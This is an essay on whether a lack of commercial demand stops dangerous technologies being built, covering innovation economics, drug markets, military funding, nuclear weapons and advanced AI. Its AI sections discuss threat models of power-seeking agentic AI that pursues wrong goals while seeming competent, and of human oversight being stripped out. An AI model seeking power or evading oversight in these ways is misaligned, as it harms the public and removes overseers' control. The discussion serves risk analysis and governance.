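# Whether a lack of commercial demand stops dangerous capabilities from being built

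## How demand influences which technologies get built

Commercial demand is the willingness of private customers to pay for a product or service. It doesn't include government purchases, research grants or investors' money, though any of these can keep a laboratory running. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how far demand steers invention, mainly to explain economic growth and advise governments on how to increase it. The argument also applies to technologies that most people don't want. If technologies are built only when customers will pay for them, a dangerous capability with no customers should never appear, and the lack of demand would protect the public about as well as a ban. (A capability is anything a technology can do, whether or not anyone sells it.) Some people expect a lack of demand to hold back certain kinds of AI in this way.

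The expectation that nobody builds what nobody will pay for combines three claims. A lack of demand might prevent a capability from being built at all, or it might only delay it, or only limit how widely it spreads once somebody has it. How reassuring these claims are depends on the danger. A delay helps only if somebody uses the extra time. Limiting how many people have a capability does little to reduce the danger from a new pathogen, which can do its harm from a single laboratory, but it matters a great deal for harms that grow with the number of users.

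Research and invention tend to go where people expect buyers, which is called demand pull, but new inventions also tend to follow from advances in knowledge, whoever may want them, which is called technology push. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, treat the two as interacting, with knowledge widening what is possible, expected returns influencing which possibilities firms take up, and experience in production and use feeding back into both. This mixed view came out of a long dispute. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, judged the empirical studies as a whole inconclusive, and Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, objected to any model in which innovation runs smoothly in one direction. Technology push is a problem for the idea that a lack of commercial demand stops dangerous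 capabilities from being built, because a capability that follows from advances in knowledge needs no buyer of its own.

### Patents and investment

*Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), by Jacob Schmookler, provided the classic evidence for demand pull, the idea that demand drives invention. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) sets out the idea's two premises. The first is that the ability to invent is widespread and people direct it toward profit. The second is that a larger market draws more invention, partly because the rewards are greater and partly because more activity gives inventive people more chances to run into problems that need solving. Schmookler counted patents on machinery and other capital goods meant for each of up to 23 industries, including petroleum refining, glass, sugar and railroads, over various periods between 1936 and 1950. Industries that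 invested more had more of these patents, almost in proportion, and differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in patent counts.

Those figures are remarkably high, and they come from a narrow sample. Schmookler's patents made up only 6 to 8 per cent of the American total for the late 1940s and early 1950s, and older trades such as clothing and lumber were overrepresented. Scherer repeated the analysis with the patents that 443 large American companies received between June 1976 and March 1977, sorting them by use across 245 manufacturing industries. Capital-goods patents were still linked to investment, but investment accounted for only about 54 per cent of the variation. For industrial materials, the best measure of demand accounted for less than 20 per cent. Patents also no longer rose in proportion to demand. An industry with 10 per cent more demand drew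 roughly 4 to 7 per cent more patents, depending on the kind of invention.

Scherer then grouped the industries that produced the inventions by how rich a body of science they had to draw on. He assigned the groups before running any analysis. Sales alone accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in how many patents an industry produced, while sales and the science groupings together accounted for 81 per cent. Electronics and organic chemistry yielded far more patents per dollar of sales than sugar refining or cement. He concluded that any adequate account needs both demand and technological opportunity.

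He dropped about a third of the patents because their uses were too broad for his team to assign them to particular industries. Any conclusion the exercise supports about demand therefore applies only to inventions with a definite user in view.

A second line of research asked individual firms where their innovations had come from, and often reported that market demand had prompted them. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and found the proposition "by no means conclusively demonstrated". Their main objection was that most of the studies defined "demand" so broadly that the word no longer meant what economists mean by it. AcaWiki's summary of the article lists further objections: the studies chose their cases by outcome, left out basic research, and often measured the spread of inventions while claiming to explain their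 origin.

On AcaWiki's reading, Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand is necessary but not sufficient for innovation. This supports the claim that technologies never get built without commercial demand only if "demand" means demand from private customers. If it also includes an army's order for a weapon, it gives no reason to expect that unprofitable weapons will go unbuilt.

### Drug markets

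Another weakness of correlations between sales and invention is that better products create larger markets. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoids this problem for medicines, and also presents a model in which too little demand stops development entirely.

In the model, companies can aim research at any type of drug. Let δ be the rate at which a dollar of research produces a better drug of a given type, π the yearly profit of whoever owns the best one, and r the interest rate. The owner keeps that profit only until a rival improves on the drug, which happens at rate n, so owning the best drug is worth π/(r + n). Companies keep entering until a dollar of research earns back a dollar, so δπ/(r + n) = 1 and therefore n = δπ − r. If δπ is no greater than r, n is zero and nobody researches that type of drug. Since π is proportional to the income of the drug's potential users,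 companies won't develop a new drug if its market is too small.

The cut-off depends on how productive research is as well as on the size of the market. If research becomes twice as productive, a market half the size is enough to justify it. In the model, only companies hoping to sell something pay for research.

Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American baby boom to test how market size affects the development of new drugs. They divided drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys to work out what share of income each age group spent on each category. They then estimated the potential market for each category by holding those shares fixed and letting only the incomes and sizes of the age groups change, so new drugs could hardly have caused the changes in market size. They compared these estimates with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1970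 and 2000. A 1 per cent larger potential market went with about 6 per cent more new drugs of all kinds, about 4 per cent more excluding generics, and 4 to 6 per cent more drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States. Since a 1 per cent rise in the potential market also went with a rise of about 4 per cent in the actual market, the supply of drugs with new active ingredients grew roughly in proportion to the actual market.

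Acemoglu and Linn's study is probably the best single piece of evidence for demand pull, but it largely leaves out the smallest markets, where their model's cut-off should apply and which matter most here. They excluded "orphan" drugs, which treat conditions affecting fewer than 200,000 people, partly because an American law gives companies special incentives to develop them. They also mention Viagra, which came out of research on high blood pressure and angina after a clinical study revealed an unexpected side effect. Viagra is an example of a by-product capability, one that appears because people were working on something else. Acemoglu and Linn showed that their model's results hold even when a large part of research leads to unintended products like this, but that result is about averages and is less reassuring about any particular dangerous by-product.

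Later work has mostly found that demand has a weaker effect. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* uses worldwide deaths from disease and national income to isolate changes in demand, and estimates that a 10 per cent larger market leads to 2.5 per cent more new treatments. In *Which Markets Don't Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern studied the expansion of Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, and found no response in drug research. They suspect this is because Medicaid pays low prices. Need does not seem to have much effect on research without good payment, which is also the usual explanation for the shortage of research on malaria.

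Demand has even less influence on work further from the finished product. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, studied Medicare Part D, which gave older Americans insurance for prescription drugs and so enlarged the market for some medicines and not others. They found no causal effect on biomedical research over the following decade, apart from limited signs of one among company scientists doing applied work. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, found a similar pattern in wind power, where filings of the most important patents, judged by how often others cited them, fell steeply just as demand was creating a market worth billions of dollars. If demand mainly affects the last steps to a product, it has little influence on the earlier work that first makes a capability possible.

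### Timing and spread

There is reasonably good evidence that demand affects when technologies are developed, with long lags. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* (2024) follows French firms whose export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Their sales rose immediately, but their patents rose two to five years later, and only among firms that were already more productive. In medicine, Acemoglu and Linn infer that research responds to expected changes in the market 10 to 20 years ahead. Expected demand can therefore influence research well before any customer appears, so a lack of customers today is weak evidence about what investors expect to sell in a decade.

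The case that demand matters is even stronger for the spread of a technology, if only because it is hard to see how a product could spread without users who find it worth the cost. Zvi Griliches showed in 1957 that American farmers' adoption of hybrid corn followed its profitability. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Boost Energy Innovation, Pull Technologies Into the Market* points out that no prototype is widely adopted without significant changes in response to user feedback, so a technology that fails to spread for lack of customers may also remain crude.

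What people buy can also differ greatly from what is technically possible. M'Hamdi and Jeong examined about 1.74 million catalogue listings of electronic components. In the typical category they studied in detail, about 1.5 per cent of listings came within a quarter of the best performance level, partly because they set that level near the top 1 per cent of a year's products. A more informative result is that, across 204 capabilities such as memory speed, adding information on the range of products, the competition between manufacturers and the turnover of the market did not improve predictions of the next large advance. They had no data on prices or sales volumes, so they tested only visible signs of market activity and did not measure demand directly.

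### Who pays when customers will not

All of these studies concern industries that have customers. A technology without customers needs a non-market funder, meaning anyone who pays for development for reasons other than sales.

Armies are the most familiar source of non-commercial demand. In 1943 the US Army needed artillery firing tables faster than people could calculate them, so it backed ENIAC, an untested machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes that became the first general-purpose electronic digital computer. Matthew Hersch, a historian of science interviewed in Haddad's *Funding the future*, believes that nobody would have built such a computer without American government money. Nobody can check this claim, but the British code-breaking computers of the same years were also a state project.

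Governments also pay for prestige, to be first or to be seen to be first, as both sides did in the space race. Scientists also pursue questions out of curiosity, with funding from a research council or a philanthropist. The null result of Byrski and colleagues is what one would expect if curiosity matters a good deal in basic research. General state funding is less targeted still and pays for knowledge or infrastructure that officials think will be useful to somebody. The Protein Data Bank, a government-backed collection of protein structures, began in 1971 and grew for decades before Google DeepMind trained an AI model that helped predict more than 200 million further structures.

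Private investors fund technologies before there are any sales, but they do so because they expect sales to follow. Jenn Gustetic, who oversaw research funding at NASA, told Haddad that private investors will accept the risk that a product or business model fails, but are much less willing to pay to find out whether a technology works at all. By her account, public money achieves the most at the stage where commercial demand is weakest.

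Public funding for research can also increase private funding. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) compared government-funded and privately funded research across industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and across French firms. Governments may favour industries that were about to grow anyway, so they used predicted changes in defence research, which depend much less on an industry's commercial prospects. They found that a 1 per cent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or firm by roughly half a per cent.

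Other studies find a smaller effect. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) reports a study of American states from 1968 to 2017 by Pallante, Russo and Roventini, in which a 1 per cent increase in military research raised private research by 0.11 to 0.14 per cent. *The Geography of Private Sector Agricultural Innovation in the USA* (2026) finds that private farm research rises with the size of a state's farm economy, but finds no significant link with public farm research once it allows for lasting differences between states. This study has no method for separating cause from correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the defence studies. The size of the effect is unsettled and may well differ between sectors. Still, a military programme can leave behind companies with a reason to continue the work, and sometimes a market too. Haddad describes how the US government became the dominant early buyer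 of transistors and integrated circuits, which pushed manufacturers to make them cheaper and more reliable.

### What historical cases can show

The statistical studies give averages for markets of ordinary size. Evidence about a dangerous capability with no private market has to come from history, which is more useful for some questions than others.

The atomic bomb had no private customers when the United States built it, so a lack of commercial demand does not always stop development. But the bomb may be a rare exception, and a lack of demand may still delay a technology or limit its spread.

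Hand-picked cases cannot show how rare it is for dangerous technologies to be built without commercial demand. Suppose a historian finds ten that were built without customers. If ten others without customers went unbuilt, lack of demand failed to stop half of them, but if 990 others went unbuilt, it failed to stop only 1 per cent. The ten known cases would look the same either way, and the unbuilt technologies are hard to count because an idea dropped after a conversation or a rejected proposal leaves few records.

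Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has gathered about 160 possible cases, many of which he says need much more analysis. Even a complete list would lean toward technologies prominent enough to be remembered, and would be least likely to include ideas that were dropped early because nobody could see a use for them.

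When a technology stalls in a poor market, the market may not be the cause, because technologies may also stall when the incentives are good. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. In these cases, some people held back despite strong incentives to go ahead.

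Comparing pairs of technologies can help explain why some get built and others do not, though it cannot show how often weak demand stops a technology from being built. If two technologies had equally poor markets and only one was built, the market cannot explain the difference. Something else must, perhaps the difficulty of the science or a funder who did not care about sales.

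## Would anyone build AI that nobody wants to buy?

A commercial brake is at work when companies leave a dangerous capability unbuilt, or build it later, because it would not be profitable. In AI, the debate over this brake mostly concerns software that pursues goals with little supervision and could do great damage if the goals are wrong. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes such a system by three properties. It outperforms the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world (agentic planning). And its model is good enough to represent what it would gain from having more power over people (strategic awareness). AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players, plans its moves but models only the board, so it has no strategic awareness.

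Carlsmith worries that a system with all three properties may seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. In 2021 he estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Few customers would knowingly buy such a system, and there is a decent case that they will prefer something else.

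### Unreliable AI as a bad product

The clearest argument that customers will reject AI they cannot control comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect people to spend a growing share of their working time specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, and think market forces will drive most of this change because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense."

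Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but didn't help in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare companies developing self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit known for its lax attitude to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the poor safety records helped cause the commercial failures.

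The car companies are good evidence that unsafe products can fail, but weaker evidence that market forces alone will make them fail, since Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Crashes are also easy to notice and to blame on somebody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on people who never bought the product. If a customer uses an AI system to make sexual images of a woman without her consent, she is harmed even though the product did what the customer wanted.

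Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They list industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They want regulation to fill the gaps that market incentives leave in AI.

Pressure from customers may also be weakest on the developer of the underlying model, where it would matter most. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an industry in which one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider of the language model may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it adds. This result is theoretical and concerns harms such as toxic output and misuse, but it is a reason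 not to assume that careful customers will make the original developer careful too.

Customers also notice some faults more easily than others. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that fails at its task from one that competently does something its designers did not intend. He compares the first to an employee who gives a bad presentation and the second to an employee who steals from the company. Buyers will usually notice when a system fails at its task, but they may keep paying for a long time for one that does good work and has the wrong goals.

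Even obvious failures may not stop sales. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, agree that failures make more autonomous systems harder to sell, but consider this a weak barrier compared with the hype and investment behind AI. They point to companies that have kept releasing systems after earlier ones failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more about how people will use AI than about what they will build. They think the risks arise mainly when somebody deploys a system, they expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. A laboratory could build a dangerous model and never sell it without contradicting their predictions about the market.

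### Narrow services instead of agents

A different argument is that customers will not need dangerous systems because safer ones will do the same work. The engineer Eric Drexler developed it at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which contrasts two ways of providing very advanced AI. One is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that can improve itself and pursue goals in almost any field. The other, which he calls comprehensive AI services, is a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft part. One of these jobs is developing new services, so the collection as a whole could eventually do anything an AGI agent could.

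Drexler uses this model to answer two common arguments that AGI agents are unavoidable. The first is that they will emerge once AI can improve itself. He replies that developers can automate AI research piece by piece with specialised tools, none of which has to be a self-improving agent. The second is that AGI agents would be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. He replies that buyers care about the work an AI system does, that no single job requires every ability, and that a general ability to develop new services would meet new demands as they arise. With separate components, developers can also test each one, limit the information it receives and use independent systems to check its work. He concludes that the practical incentives for developing AGI agents "appear surprisingly weak".

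Carlsmith lists several reasons why an automated economy might not need agents that plan and understand their strategic situation. Many tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, don't seem to need them, and specialised systems often do specialised work better. He also warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need.

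Carlsmith's main reply is that planning is extremely useful. Running a profitable business, designing experiments and winning a war all involve choosing actions for their effects in a complicated world that offers few chances for trial and error. Software that cannot plan leaves much of the most valuable work to people. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who uses the everyday example of a map to argue that people really want to be at their destination rather than just get good directions.

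A market for narrow services could also produce an agent if the services are combined. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with four systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the four systems pursue earnings, although none does so alone. People could carry out some of the steps as a safeguard, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove those people as the rest of the system gets faster. Drexler is more optimistic and argues that human oversight need not slow AI research.

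Carlsmith also suggested that the AI of 2021 might hint at what the economy would want, since it mostly lacked either planning or strategic awareness. That suggestion now looks weaker. Chan and colleagues describe companies using systems that learn by pursuing a goal to cool data centres, manage supply chains and recommend videos. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on agents that could act on their own in almost every kind of task.

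Which capabilities get built depends on how developers make AI systems as well as on what customers want. Carlsmith points out that the cheapest way to automate many narrow tasks may be to train one broadly capable system and then adapt it, especially where there is little data on each task. This is roughly how developers came to make general-purpose models, which are trained for many kinds of task, so customers cannot order and pay for each ability separately. Looking back at his report about four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought that his abstract model still fitted well, but that technology based on language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Customers may still buy narrow services, as he expected, but if one broad model provides them all, their purchases also pay for its other abilities.

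Bengio and colleagues propose deliberately building an alternative to AI agents, which they call Scientist AI. Its developers would train it to explain observations and estimate probabilities, with no goals to pursue in the world. If it worked, customers could have many of the benefits of advanced AI without buying an agent, which would strengthen Drexler's argument. But an operator could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and telling it the results. Because of this risk, Bengio and colleagues also call for security measures and regulation.

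Drexler never relied on weak incentives to prevent AGI agents. He expected advanced AI services to make such agents easier to build, and thought somebody would probably build one "unless actively prevented" because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI. He also worried that people would build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. Such an agent may appeal to its owner even if it adds nothing useful to the economy.

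### If everyone knows the system is dangerous

A lack of commercial demand should be most effective at preventing dangerous AI when the danger is severe, well understood and likely to harm the system's creators. Grace (2022) comes closest to stating the strong version of this argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She imagines a machine that sprays excrement in people's eyes. Engineers could build it, but probably nobody has, because it has no value. If some kinds of AI would do their creators far more harm than good, she argues, they are at least as useless, and "there is not some deep economic force pulling us to make them".

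She grants that people might still build such a system by mistake, because they are wrong about whether it is safe, or because it really is good for the people deciding, since the costs come late or fall on others. In her essay she argues for deliberately slowing AI down, which would hardly be necessary if the market were already doing it. Drexler expects AGI agents despite weak practical incentives, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation as well as market discipline. None of them holds that a lack of demand alone would keep dangerous AI from being built.

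Grace had examined the conditions more closely a few months earlier, as the main author of AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one of its examples, someone who needs legal help can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The customer believes that the AI lawyer has bad goals and that people are gradually losing control of the world by handing resources to such systems. But a single purchase adds very little to the problem, and avoiding it costs $9,900, so even a customer who cares a good deal about humanity may buy the AI lawyer's services despite these beliefs.

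The same reasoning can apply to a developer who must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is the one that threatens humanity. Suppose this person values humanity's future ten times as much as their career. A 1 per cent chance of losing that future then matters as much to them as losing a tenth of their career, so they have a reason to go ahead if they would lose more than that by cancelling the project. The reason is stronger if other companies would deploy a similar model anyway, because stopping would then prevent less harm.

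These examples show that people can still have an incentive to create a danger they know about, but not how common this is. They also depend on the harm being uncertain, distant or shared. Grace's argument that nobody has a reason to build a dangerous system still holds if the system would very probably kill the person who switched it on and that person knows this. Bengio and colleagues doubt that developers will judge the risk impartially, since people tend to believe what suits their interests and their view of themselves as good. They add that a few people would like more intelligent AI to replace humanity, and that the risk of extinction would not deter them.

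### Reasons to build that do not depend on sales

Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect increasingly agentic systems, meaning systems that pursue goals over long periods with less instruction and less human involvement. The first is profit. More agentic systems need less human labour and may find solutions that people would miss, as when AlphaGo won with a move that had baffled human observers. If such systems sell well, lack of demand will not hold back their development. The other reasons matter more here because they could still apply if there were no customers.

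Armed forces may want systems that can act faster than an enemy that relies on people to make decisions. Chan and colleagues fear that if one country introduces such systems, others will feel obliged to follow, as happened with nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Military buyers may value the same autonomy that would worry a private customer, so a poor commercial product may still be a useful weapon.

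Curiosity and prestige motivate individual scientists as well as companies and states. Companies can use impressive research to attract talented staff, and governments can use it to demonstrate their country's strength. Chan and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet" despite believing that governments would use AI to terrorise people. They also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of systems that learn from rewards, who called creating beings far more intelligent than humans a "great and glorious goal". Some of the people best able to build such systems have therefore wanted to for reasons other than money, although two quotations are not enough to establish how much research these motives would support without any prospect of sales.

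Chan and colleagues also list the absence of regulation, although this is not a motive. Without regulation, there may be nothing else to stop a project if a lack of demand doesn't.

Their last reason is that agency may emerge without anyone intending it. Language models trained to predict text have developed abilities that nobody specifically trained for, including arithmetic and learning from a few examples. In one experiment they cite, telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its sequential reasoning, which is useful for long tasks. Carlsmith similarly argues that if planning is useful for many kinds of work, sufficiently thorough training for any of them might produce it, perhaps without the designers noticing. He gives this argument less weight than the usefulness of planning, and says he would be substantially comforted if agents turned out not to be uniquely useful. Unintended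 emergence is still the more serious problem for the idea that a lack of demand stops dangerous capabilities, because a developer that never decided to build a capability had no chance to reject it as unprofitable.

Chan and colleagues say their list raises their own subjective estimate of how likely more agentic systems are, and it can't support much more than that. The list identifies possible funders and causes but doesn't measure how much any of them would contribute if sales disappeared.

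### Valuable technologies that people did not pursue

The AI Impacts case studies describe technologies that stalled despite strong incentives to develop them. Geoengineering to limit global warming might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research on it. Safety regulation made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned nuclear power. Challenge trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers didn't run one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials, largely because of ethical objections that review boards enforce.

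Rick Korzekwa, who summarised the case studies, concludes that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when regulation backs them up. Scientists have particular influence early on. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke a taboo by publishing on using aerosols to cool the planet, and within two years the number of geoengineering papers had grown more than twentyfold. Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the cases is that much of the benefit would have gone to the public, so it is unclear how strongly any company or government was tempted.

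Grace gives a longer list of technologies that she guesses are valuable and that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, including the cloning and genetic modification of humans. The US Food and Drug Administration prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also notes that some valuable technologies take a long time to develop even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time.

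These examples are encouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AI, but they give little support to the commercial brake. In most of them, norms and rules led people to hold back despite the potential value. Norms and rules can also survive a change in the market. A regulator can keep refusing permission after a wealthy buyer appears, whereas a restraint based only on missing demand ends as soon as somebody is willing to pay. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, criticises attempts to stop AI from spreading as brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. The same criticism applies to relying on a lack of customers.

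The nuclear case shows one way poor sales can slow a technology. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a roughly constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition reduced construction, which left fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. A lack of customers could have the same effect. Korzekwa is very uncertain whether AI would follow this pattern, because developers may make progress toward dangerous systems with little deployment. He also points out that halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

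### An invented example of a delay

The protection that slower progress might give depends on the developer's budget. In an example with invented figures, a dangerous AI capability costs $1 billion to develop and has no customers. A state with $2 billion to spend can build it now, but a laboratory with a $10 million grant has to wait until the cost has fallen a hundredfold.

If the cost starts at C and falls by a factor of g each year, a funder with a budget of B must wait ln(C/B)/ln(g) years. If the cost falls threefold each year, the laboratory waits about 4.2 years. If commercial research stops and the cost falls only 1.5-fold each year, the laboratory waits about 11.4 years.

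| Budget | Wait if the cost falls threefold a year | Wait if the cost falls 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | None | None |
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |

The lack of customers does not delay the state, but it delays the laboratory by an additional 7.2 years, in which governments could prepare defences or agree on rules. The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. The laboratory would wait 6.6 years with a twofold fall each year, and only two years with a tenfold fall.

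A lack of customers for this one capability also wouldn't be enough to produce the slower rate. If other, profitable products use the same chips and training methods, companies will keep making those chips and methods cheaper, which will make the dangerous capability cheaper too. The longer waits in the table would apply only if the capability depended on methods with few other commercial uses, or if demand for AI collapsed overall.

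Suppose the capability is a by-product. A company spends $1 billion training a model to write software, and the dangerous capability appears in the same model for an additional $100,000. The company will train the model if it expects software customers to cover the cost, even though nobody would pay for the dangerous capability. The state then no longer has to fund the work itself. Hacking ability in general-purpose models may be a real example.

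If removing the capability once it exists would cost the company $20 million in extra work and lost performance, the company will leave it in unless a regulator, its customers or its own staff give it a reason worth at least that much to remove it. Carlsmith gives a similar example in which people will pay for tables and the cheapest material is flammable wood. Manufacturers then have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

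## Nuclear explosives as weapons and as a commercial product

In the invented example, a lack of customers delays a laboratory with a small grant but makes no difference to a state that can pay the whole cost. Nuclear explosives are a real case for comparison. The United States government developed them as weapons for its own forces and built tens of thousands without ever having a private customer for them. It later tried to turn nuclear explosives into a service for industry, which never became a business despite having interested companies and a price list.

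### The atomic bomb

The United States and Britain began the Manhattan Project, their wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1945 it had cost $1.89 billion, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, compares a rounded $2 billion with the roughly $300 billion that the United States spent on the whole war, a share of a little under 1 per cent. The army spent about three times as much on tanks. The money paid for four bombs. The government tested one in New Mexico, dropped two on Japan and never used the fourth.

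About 84 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that produced the material for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them, received 4 per cent. The government was paying for a new industry and was the only buyer of its one product. Private companies did much of the work, and DuPont, for example, helped to build plants. But these companies were paid through government contracts, so their involvement does not show commercial demand.

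### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, and in 1949 its supporters expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. According to the Nuclear Museum, an early conference of scientists had judged it feasible but had no estimate of its cost or how long it would take. Work went slowly until September 1949, when President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, then pressed his colleagues to consider the hydrogen bomb.

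The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war. Eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) met at the end of October, and none would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They objected mainly because its power would have no upper limit except the difficulty of delivering it, and using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale.

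Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build a hydrogen bomb. They argued that the existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation, that building the new weapon would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that holding back would set an example. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

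The committee wanted the government to tell the public that the weapon had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications". The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman, lists the absence of any apparent peacetime application among the technical premises that all five commissioners accepted, supporters and opponents of the bomb alike. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, used this as a diplomatic argument against the bomb. He wrote that if the United States set out to make something so destructive with no peaceful purpose, much of the world would conclude that it had given up on peace. Nobody in these documents objects that the bomb would not pay for itself.

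Even the hydrogen bomb's military value was in doubt. The committee could not say whether it would destroy a given area more cheaply than ordinary atomic bombs. The commissioners accepted that a hydrogen bomb programme might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with making more atomic bombs.

Three of the five commissioners, including Lilienthal, advised Truman against developing the thermonuclear weapon at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control, then develop the weapon if that failed and the military agreed. Dean mainly feared that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, made the same case and addressed the moral objection. He wrote that the atomic bomb had also looked like a weapon of unprecedented destruction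 when scientists first proposed it, and that a 1945 panel including some of the 1949 advisers had recommended research on thermonuclear reactions.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, thought it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon while the United States did not. They thought the country could afford it and that the military reasons for building it decisively outweighed any social, psychological or moral objections. They added that an American decision not to build it would not stop others from doing so.

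Truman sided with them and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman (1950), *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). The only reason he gave was his duty to see that the country could defend itself. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, he complained that the military was "blitzing" him into it but seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy paper from later that year, contains the same fear of falling behind, along with the less defensive reason that the United States could put more pressure on the Soviet Union if it got the weapon first.

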